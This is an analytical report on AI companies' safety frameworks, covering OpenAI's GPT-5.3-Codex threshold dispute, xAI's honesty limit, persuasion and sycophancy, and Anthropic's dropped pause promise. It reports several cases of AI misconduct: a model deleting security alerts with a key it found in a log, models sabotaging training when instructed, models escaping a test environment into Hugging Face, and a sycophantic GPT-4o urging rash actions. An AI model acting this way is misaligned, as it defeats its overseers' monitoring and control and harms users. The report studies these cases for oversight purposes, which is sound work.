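OpenAI had a respectable reason for the change, since it had called its original risk levels speculative and a threshold that nobody can test does little to constrain anyone. Anthropic had already reduced its threshold for self-copying to a checkpoint in October 2024. The drawback is that a company has lighter duties when it fails to measure something, so it has less reason to hurry with the tests. OpenAI could have kept the old threshold and treated a missing test as a reason for caution, as Anthropic temporarily did with biological weapons.

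The 2025 version did add one firm commitment covering models used inside the company. OpenAI listed it under "High" cybersecurity capability, a level that a model reached ten months later.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the rating as a precaution. The model had passed all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company could not rule out "High" ability, although it had no definitive evidence of it.

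For a "High" rating, the framework requires protection against theft and, before public release, against misuse. For "large-scale internal deployment", it also requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and gives examples in an appendix.

*Misalignment* means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI tied the requirement to hacking because a model skilled at it might break out of its *sandbox*, the closed environment in which it runs, or disable the software that monitors it. The danger begins when staff use the model widely on the company's own systems, even if no customers use it.

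OpenAI did not claim to have met this requirement. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when "High" hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had enough autonomy to qualify.

For each threshold in OpenAI's framework, one column describes the harm that might follow and another lists the safeguards. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the harm column, where OpenAI states that a model able both to bypass its controls and to act alone for long periods could undermine the company's defences against every other risk. The list of safeguards does not include this condition.

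OpenAI's reading is reasonable because the safeguards are meant to prevent a particular harm, and if that harm requires two abilities, a model with only one of them does not pose that risk. OpenAI had also called the entries "guidelines" and asked its staff to choose safeguards based on how each release could plausibly lead to harm.

The appendix cited in the requirement supports the opposite reading. It lists five claims OpenAI could make to show that it had dealt with misalignment, and the first is that the model cannot act autonomously. If the requirement applied only to autonomous models, OpenAI would hardly ever need that claim. The more natural reading is that a "High" hacking rating triggers the requirement, which OpenAI may then meet by showing that the model is not autonomous enough to be dangerous.

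On that reading, OpenAI needed evidence it did not have. The appendix suggests supporting the claim with tests of long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or threshold for this ability and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer.

OpenAI could not easily have relied on supervision either. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but the system reviewed a model's actions only afterwards. The company conceded that this did not prevent harm well enough to support the formal safeguards report its framework calls for. It did think the monitoring suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. OpenAI could have built on this to argue that the model was safe because it was well aligned, but it did not present such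 an argument as meeting the requirement.

The test results left it unclear how autonomous the model was. Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a set that required planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. But in OpenAI's own simulated networks, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model set off too many alarms, found a key left in a log, and used it to delete the alerts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours.

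Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, instructed the model to sabotage the training of another model. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, though it rarely deceived anyone of its own accord. OpenAI had based its safety argument about autonomy mainly on what the model could not do, and Apollo noted that these gains might weaken arguments of that kind.

OpenAI also handled uncertainty inconsistently. It treated the model as "High" in hacking because it could not rule that ability out. For autonomy, where its tests were weaker, it relied on the model not having demonstrated the ability. If it had applied the hacking standard to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards even under its own interpretation of the framework.

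Critics objected within days. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore a California law that makes such frameworks binding. The group noted that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was unambiguous. OpenAI replied that the model had gone through its full testing and governance process, and that experts including its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the finding on autonomy. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

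The critics' reading of the text is better, though OpenAI may well be telling the truth about what it intended. The company made the problem worse by publishing its interpretation in the same document that announced the release, when it had much to lose from a different interpretation. Amending the framework a month earlier would have invited the complaint that Anthropic faced over its insider footnote, but everyone would have known which rule applied. Instead, the Safety Advisory Group assessed the model, the company interpreted the rule, and no outside body could resolve the disagreement before release.

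### Longer tasks and the return of the question

The argument about GPT-5.3-Codex centered on the ability to work on long tasks, which OpenAI's models were quickly acquiring. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that when some staff began using a model trained for such tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring it, the company wrote new tests and built a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging one action at a time. OpenAI says the monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who then decides whether the alarm was false.

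This was an improvement on the February system, which could only review what a model had already done. It also meant that OpenAI staff temporarily lost access to a capable model. But the company acted because it had seen failures. It had published no autonomy threshold that would have required it to act, and outsiders had no rule for judging when access could safely be restored.

That same week, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. In an interview for *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, returned to the February dispute. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnston argued that they clearly had the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. If he was right, widespread internal use now required the misalignment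 safeguards even under OpenAI's own interpretation.

The incident shows that within six months of the February interpretation, OpenAI had models that met the extra condition on any ordinary understanding of the words. It still had no published test for identifying when they did. This does not show that OpenAI misjudged the earlier model, because the incident involved two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one that OpenAI had not released.

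OpenAI had promised in February to make its intended meaning explicit in a later version of the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing one. OpenAI had already used the phrase "loss of control" more directly in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators in May. That document defined the phrase as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and included cases in which a model evades its developer's controls. The agents that escaped their test environment in July fit that description well.

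### xAI's limit of 50 percent

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adopted a numerical threshold in August 2025. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the company's framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on the MASK benchmark. MASK pressures a model to make a false statement and checks whether its answer contradicts what it says under neutral questioning. Dishonesty is relevant to loss of control because a model that deceives its users or developers is harder to supervise.

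One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9 percent. According to Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, xAI justified the release by saying that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

There is some case for the exemption, because MASK tests what a model says in conversation, and its score may be a poor guide to how the model behaves when asked to repair a program. But Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on a user's behalf. A coding model can run commands and change files, and the person using it often relies on its own report of its work. If it falsely reports that it has tested a change, any mistake in it may go straight into working software.

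Even if the exemption was justified, xAI should have written it into the rule. It released the coding model only a week after the framework, so it must have known the model was coming and probably had a good idea of how it would score. A limit that covered only general-purpose assistants would have been weaker, but readers could have judged the limit as it actually applied.

With xAI's numeric limit on dishonesty, anyone could see at once that a score of 71.9 was above the limit of 50, without interpreting a system card or guessing at the model's abilities. The argument then moved to which models the rule covered. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, people disagreed about both what the rule required and what the model could do. A reliable measure of autonomy would have settled only the second disagreement.

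xAI's next result raised a different difficulty. Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later model, scored 49 percent. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the description of it as just below the threshold makes sense only if it is the rate of dishonesty. The model therefore passed, although it lied in almost half of the test cases. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a score near the middle by about three percentage points in either direction, so 49 percent is hard to distinguish from a failure.

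A fixed limit gives any developer a reason to train a model to score just under it, though the result does not show that xAI did so. Training against a known benchmark can improve the score without making a model more honest elsewhere. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some questions secret, having an outsider run the test, and deciding beforehand which model version and instructions to use. They would also have to explain why the limit is 50 percent and not 20, which requires some evidence about how scores relate to real harm.

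Even a well-designed honesty test would miss part of the risk. When Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during tests in 2026, the company found that they had been reckless but had not tried to hide anything. A model like that could stay well within a limit on lying and still do serious damage.

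## Persuasion and emotional reliance

Persuasion is the only one of the four risks in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework that the company later dropped altogether. It removed the category in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added a similar one to its own framework. A related danger, *emotional reliance*, arises when people depend on a chatbot so heavily that their relationships or wellbeing suffer. OpenAI named this risk in August 2024 and studied it, but did not add it to its standard safety testing until October 2025. By then the company had already had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and encouraged rash decisions.

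### OpenAI's thresholds and test results

In December 2023, OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, but a model could produce persuasive content up to its level of skill at almost no cost. It therefore defined each level of persuasion risk by comparison with human persuaders.

| Level | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI thought could follow |
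|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Very little, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing or conversation, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Cheap help for biased journalism, election campaigns and scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

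As with the other categories, a model that scored "High" after safeguards could not be released, and one that scored "Critical" could not be developed further. Persuasion had therefore reached the third of the five steps, a threshold with a stated consequence, although it is hard to say how anyone would measure a country-wide change agent.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card*, published that August, describes two persuasion experiments with thresholds that OpenAI had set in advance. One compared how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbots changed people's opinions on political topics with how much articles by professional writers did. The model was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI judged that this put GPT-4o marginally into "Medium" for persuasion. It rated the model "Low" in the other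 three categories, so persuasion alone determined the overall rating.

The second experiment tested the model's voice on more than 3,800 people in US states where the Senate race was not close. Its audio clips shifted opinions 78 percent as much as recordings of people did, and its conversations 65 percent as much as conversations with people. A week later, both effects had almost vanished. OpenAI rated the voice's persuasion risk "Low".

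Later models also stayed at "Medium". OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gives that rating to a small reasoning model, and OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) gives it to the research tool that the company released in February 2025. By then OpenAI was using different tests:

- **ChangeMyView** uses posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human graders compared replies from models and people, and the models' replies came out as more persuasive about 80 to 90 percent of the time.
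- **MakeMePay** casts one model as a con artist and GPT-4o as someone who has just received $100. Deep research got a payment in 36 percent of conversations.
- **MakeMeSay** requires a model to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word. Deep research succeeded 24 percent of the time and o3-mini 62 percent.

These results are weaker evidence about real persuasion than those from the GPT-4o experiments. Graders in the first test judged how convincing a reply looked, not whether it changed anyone's mind. In the other two tests, the target was another AI model. OpenAI acknowledged part of the problem, writing that real influence also depends on personalisation, distribution and repeated contact, and that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion.

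It also argued that deep research was too slow and expensive for a mass campaign. Speed and cost are relevant to risk, but the thresholds were based on how persuasive a model was, and a slow model can be just as persuasive as a fast one.

OpenAI seems never to have delayed a product because of persuasion risks. The nearest thing to an exception was a passage that appeared to link the company's persuasion research to its decision not to offer its deep research tool to outside developers. According to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn’t bringing deep research to its API just yet*, OpenAI then said that it had worded the passage incorrectly and that the two were unrelated.

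### The removal of April 2025

Seven weeks after the deep research card, OpenAI published the second version of its framework, which left out persuasion. To be tracked, a risk now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021, at least at the same scale or cost) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but did not assess them against each criterion. It said that many of these risks needed society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of AI content.

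Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would no longer assess its models for persuasion risks before releasing them. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists what the company would rely on instead. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, prohibits using them to manipulate political views. The company would also restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse, including covert influence operations.

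The investigations did continue, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, credits OpenAI with regular reports on the malicious uses it has disrupted. But investigators can find an influence operation only once it has begun, and usage rules cover customers who manipulate other people. Neither investigations nor usage rules would stop a company from releasing a model that was itself dangerously persuasive to the person using it.

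Whether persuasion fails the criteria depends on how persuasive the model is. OpenAI's wording mainly emphasizes severity. A stolen election does not in itself kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, so much of what the 2023 framework covered no longer meets the criteria. But a model at the old "Critical" level, able to control states, could surely cause harm on that scale.

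The "net new" criterion does little to exclude persuasion. OpenAI counts even an old harm, such as propaganda or fraud, as new if AI makes it possible at a much lower cost, and low cost was the company's original reason for tracking persuasion.

A better argument for the removal is that this risk is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than the risk of a chemical attack. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended the removal partly on those grounds. Persuasion can also be beneficial. Goldman and Kahn mention research in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A test that measures only persuasive skill cannot distinguish beneficial persuasion from manipulation.

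The last criterion has drawn the most detailed objection. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that a company can reasonably leave out harms that people can repair afterwards. But he points out that persuasion may leave people unwilling to repair them, because they "would be persuaded not to". A sufficiently persuasive model could even convince its testers that it was not persuasive. He thinks the problem begins well below "Critical".

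The argument is strong for a model at the top of the old scale but much weaker for the models of 2025. In OpenAI's voice experiment, people's opinions had almost returned to where they started within a week of a single clip or conversation. However, OpenAI had noted that real influence operations often involve repeated exposure.

OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case for not treating persuasion as an urgent danger, but a weak one for dropping it completely. It could have moved persuasion to its research categories, as it did with most of autonomy. OpenAI said it has those categories partly because some risks are hard to measure, and listing persuasion there would have committed the company to little more than further study. The research categories do still include two parts of persuasion. Long-range autonomy covers tricking people during a cyberattack, and another entry covers models that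 deceive their overseers.

Other critics suspected worse motives. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies were giving risks a lower priority just as their models came close to posing them. These suspicions are understandable because OpenAI published the change right before it released its o3 model. But the old rule would probably have allowed that release anyway, since deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, had scored "Medium". OpenAI did give up a constraint on future models, but there is little sign that it needed to do so to release o3.

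Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, argued that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian societies. A framework with a threshold of thousands of victims will miss harm to individuals unless the cases together reach that number.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

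On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to the misuse risks in its framework. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations.

Google reached the opposite conclusion from OpenAI partly because it counts different harms. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) distinguishes harms of process, in which manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, from harms of outcome. Google tracks only harms of outcome, but these include economic, physical and psychological harm and damage to democracy, and it does not require a harm to be immediate or irreversible.

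Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires a *safety case* for a model that reaches a misuse threshold. This is a written argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. Google must review the safety case before releasing the model publicly, and must also protect the model's files against theft. The company keeps considerable discretion. For example, it may take into account that a rival has already released a similar model with weaker safeguards.

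Google applied the threshold to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. It found that the model was more effective at manipulation than a comparison without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier Gemini models. The model stayed below the *alert threshold*, which Google sets lower than the actual threshold to give early warning. In its summary of results, Google gave scores for hacking but described the manipulation results only in words. The comparison with earlier models is reassuring only if those models were safe, and Google had introduced the threshold just two months before it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. The company called both the threshold and its assessment exploratory.

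Google DeepMind has since put more work into measuring manipulation. In March it described a study that recorded participants' attitudes and then randomly assigned them to material without AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions (Google DeepMind, 2026). Afterwards the researchers measured attitudes again and checked whether participants also behaved differently. The method measures both how often a model attempts manipulation and how well it works. This is much closer to the real danger than testing whether one model can trick another out of $100, and it weakens the argument that developers cannot usefully test for this risk.

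*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* confirms that Google also kept the category when it next revised its framework, on 17 April 2026. This is modest evidence for the fifth step, though no model had yet made the promise hard to keep.

A threshold does not by itself make a company's models behave better. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tests whether models will try to persuade people of harmful or false ideas when asked. In August 2025 it found that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models almost always made the attempt when the topic was controversial or conspiratorial. Even the most cautious model did so about a quarter of the time when the topic was plainly harmful. A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever tried to persuade people on plainly harmful topics, while Gemini 3 Pro was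 worse than its predecessors.

OpenAI's models improved after it dropped persuasion from its framework, while Google's got worse around the time it added persuasion to its own. The two results about Gemini 3 Pro are compatible because FAR.AI measured willingness, while Google's threshold mainly concerns ability. Google's framework requires extra safeguards against manipulation only once a model reaches that threshold. Below it, a model's refusals depend on ordinary training, which OpenAI had improved without a threshold.

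### Emotional reliance and the flattering update

OpenAI discussed emotional reliance in the same GPT-4o system card that reported the persuasion tests. During early testing, some users spoke to the model as though they had a bond with it, for example by saying "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases seemed harmless but needed further investigation. It suggested that talking to a model might help lonely people but also reduce their need for human contact, and that a model that remembers personal details could encourage dependence. The company said it intended to study the subject further but gave no date, test or threshold. When the card was published, the text version of GPT-4o had already been in ChatGPT for three months.

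OpenAI did follow up with research. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) cites the system card, and OpenAI referred to its research on emotional wellbeing when it removed persuasion from the framework on 15 April. Nine days later, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o that showed how little this research had affected its release decisions.

The update made the model *sycophantic*, telling users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial separately, including one that rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had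 limited flattery. The thumbs-up data probably added to the problem, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. None of its pre-release tests checked for sycophancy, and it admitted that its research on emotional reliance had not "become part of the deployment process".

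OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. This was a fast response to a fault in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour clearly violated OpenAI's Model Spec, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI had just named the Model Spec as one of its replacements for the persuasion category. The written rule did not prevent the fault because nobody had tested whether the model followed it.

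Keeping persuasion in the framework would probably not have prevented the episode. OpenAI's persuasion tests measured whether a model could change people's minds, whereas a sycophantic model reinforces what they already think. GPT-4o had also scored far below the level that would have blocked a release.

On 2 May OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. The promise did not specifically include tests for emotional reliance, which came later.

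| Date | What OpenAI did about emotional reliance |
|---|---|
| 8 August 2024 | Named the risk and promised further study |
| By April 2025 | Published research on emotional use of ChatGPT |
| 24–28 April 2025 | Released the sycophantic update and began withdrawing it |
| 2 May 2025 | Admitted that its research on reliance played no part in release decisions |
| August 2025 | Launched GPT-5 before its new test for reliance existed |
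| 3 October 2025 | Updated GPT-5 to respond better to signs of reliance and distress |
| 27 October 2025 | Added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests |

The acknowledgment led to research, but OpenAI changed its release process only after the public failure. It began routine testing almost fifteen months after naming the risk and six months after withdrawing the update. The company tied its new sycophancy tests directly to that episode, but the cause of the reliance tests is less certain. OpenAI says that they built on its earlier research, so the acknowledgment may have made them easier to develop even if it did not make them urgent.

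Lawsuits added to the pressure. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reports, OpenAI and Google faced a growing number of wrongful-death claims alleging that their chatbots had encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who then killed themselves. These allegations concern something more specific than emotional reliance. OpenAI already had standard tests for suicide and self-harm, so the suits are not evidence that it had ignored that risk, but they raise the question of whether its tests were good enough. The press has covered such suits since at least 2025, and they may have influenced both the October changes and the withdrawn update.

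### What the new tests measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 clinicians on reliance, self-harm and conditions such as psychosis. It distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment. That would be 750,000 people, based on the 500 million weekly users it had reported in the spring. The company warns that such rare conversations are hard to detect, so the true figure could be quite different.

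OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5's score on the new test of emotional reliance rose from 0.507 for the August version to 0.976 for the October version, where 1 would mean no unacceptable answers. The August score looks especially bad because OpenAI built the test around conversations that its existing models handled poorly. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, written after the August launch, had cited GPT-5's progress in avoiding unhealthy reliance. Both claims can be true, since GPT-5 may have been better than GPT-4o and still have failed on about half the difficult cases.

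The October score also depends on AI models as graders. When clinicians judged answers to difficult conversations about reliance, they found 42 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That is a solid improvement, but less impressive than the near-perfect score. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time across the sensitive topics, so part of the difficulty is that experts disagree about what makes a good answer.

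Routine testing is a firmer promise than the one OpenAI made in 2024, because outsiders can check whether each new system card includes a score. However, OpenAI did not announce a minimum score. It had said in May that bad behaviour could block a launch, but it could still decide for itself how much emotional reliance would be too much.

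## The promise to pause and its withdrawal

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough, which is the strongest commitment any AI developer has made. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, having never announced a halt under it. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, but mainly as something for several companies to do together.

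### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic describes the promise in its policy's changelog as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Because the promise covered training, it could apply even to models that were never released to customers. Anthropic now says it had also committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did.

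The promise to pause survived two and a half years of revisions, but Anthropic never said much about what would trigger it. The company had described the safeguards for ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left those for higher levels mostly unspecified. An early rule required it to define the tests for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped that rule as needlessly complex and committed instead to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It activated ASL-3 two months later, but in February 2026 the higher levels were still largely undefined, which made it hard to hold the company to its promise to wait for adequate safeguards.

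The promise still had an effect. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, believes that the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without a very similar promise. Researchers prioritized the classifiers that block dangerous biology largely because the policy required results. The policy also helped get busy people in many departments to cooperate on work that most of them were not responsible for. Karnofsky thinks the effect on security was more mixed, partly because staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required.

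### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of the policy, from 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
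| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Extend such protections to more uses and advise governments | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much better security |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the remaining risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
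| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and study its models more closely | A strong argument that neither powerful states, nor company insiders up to the chief executive, nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic said it expected to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and sabotage. It did not say the same about novel weapons or automated research, where the recommendations are most demanding and the old promise to pause would have mattered most.

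Anthropic must still delay in two situations, which are set out in an appendix about competitors. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every rival that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument, and Anthropic has fallen behind their standard of safety.

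A "highly capable" model is one that meets the threshold for automated research, so under the February text both duties depend on Anthropic deciding that a model has crossed that threshold or soon will. Anthropic also needs evidence about its rivals' unreleased models, and will seldom have it. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and expects it to have little effect in either direction.

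Anthropic also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, risk reports and external review. The roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" but promises to grade itself on them, and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. The risk reports appear every three to six months and must explain why the benefits of Anthropic's models justify the risks. External review is required only in the narrow circumstances described earlier, although Anthropic said it was already running pilots.

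The most useful addition may be a disclosure rule for cases where Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because rivals would impose much the same risk anyway. It must then publish what it knows about those rivals, how the comparison affected its decision, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Under the old policy, the company was supposed to stop at that point, whereas now it must explain its decision, and outsiders can at least check whether it has done so.

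### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons for the withdrawal. First, thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, so it could seldom tell other companies and governments that a model was definitely dangerous. It had supported a long laboratory trial on biological weapons, but the results were unclear, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. RAND says its top security level, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

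Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining the higher levels so that it could easily meet them. It rejected that as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and announcing the retreat openly was more honest. But it withdrew the promise because it feared a future in which a careful developer stops while careless ones carry on, a situation it conceded "has not yet arisen".

Karnofsky gave a franker account on the day of the release. He had helped METR develop such policies in 2023 and wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments. He is married to one of Anthropic's founders, so he has a large personal stake in the company. He says a voluntary pause was never one of his main hopes for these policies. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, give regulators something to copy and spread knowledge of the risks.

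Karnofsky's main complaint is about the incentives the policy created. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds, for biological weapons and AI research, within two years. Staff generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time except by pausing, possibly for years, or by restricting models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He therefore thought that declaring a threshold crossed would have had terrible consequences for the company and the world. Anyone writing a risk assessment would have been under constant pressure to argue that the models lacked the dangerous ability or that the safeguards were good enough.

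This is the best argument for the change, and other evidence fits it. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about Opus 4.6 under the old policy's threshold, it followed up only with people who had given worrying answers, although METR found no sign that it had pressed them. But accepting the argument means accepting that a company's finding about its own model may depend on the consequences of that finding. Anthropic responded by making those consequences less severe. It could have removed the same pressure and kept its promise by letting an outsider make the finding.

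### Replies from people who had relied on it

Critics objected less to Anthropic's reasoning than to the conflict between its decision and what its staff had told them before. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had said that the policy would bind the company even when it wanted to break it. Another said that people had chosen jobs based on the promise. These critics had expected Anthropic to revise the details of the safeguards, but they regarded the removal of the pause commitment as a broken promise.

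Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a first attempt at such a policy to change beyond recognition. He accepted that the complaint was probably partly true but said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He also wished the original text had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Another defender argued that the policies had always depended on governments turning them into law, and that this now looked very unlikely.

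The critics are right about how most readers would have understood the promise. Private assurances from employees are weak evidence of what a company committed to, but Anthropic itself described the old policy as applying regardless of what rivals did. As one critic pointed out, a company has not really committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. That problem applies to every voluntary framework. Such a promise can still make backing out more damaging, and doing so did hurt Anthropic's reputation somewhat, but the damage was evidently bearable.

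Anthropic could have taken the less drastic option of keeping the promise until it had to use the old policy's escape clause, under which it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Karnofsky considered this but leaned against it. Using the clause would have been embarrassing. When METR introduced these policies in 2023, it advised any company invoking such a clause to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

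### Competitor clauses at other companies

Anthropic's rivals already had similar flexibility, but they had not first promised as much. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind also allows itself to respond to rivals with weaker safeguards, and it keeps more discretion over when to do so.

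Meta's February 2025 framework builds a comparison with rivals' models into its risk thresholds. A model reaches the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model does not reach that level, so Meta would not have to announce an exception.

OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check because it requires an announcement and sets a minimum, but the minimum is low. If a rival releases a dangerous model with no safeguards, OpenAI need only do somewhat better, and a third company could then do slightly worse than OpenAI. The clause is better than Anthropic's current policy in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released something. Anthropic no longer has to wait for others to act and can go ahead because it expects them to.

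### Calls to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon design and train their own successors without people directing each step, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. According to Fortune (2026), it supported a pause only if several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped on the same terms. A summary by Fudan University adds that the pause would need effective verification. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found that the company gave few specifics beyond a comparison with treaties on intermediate-range missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine.

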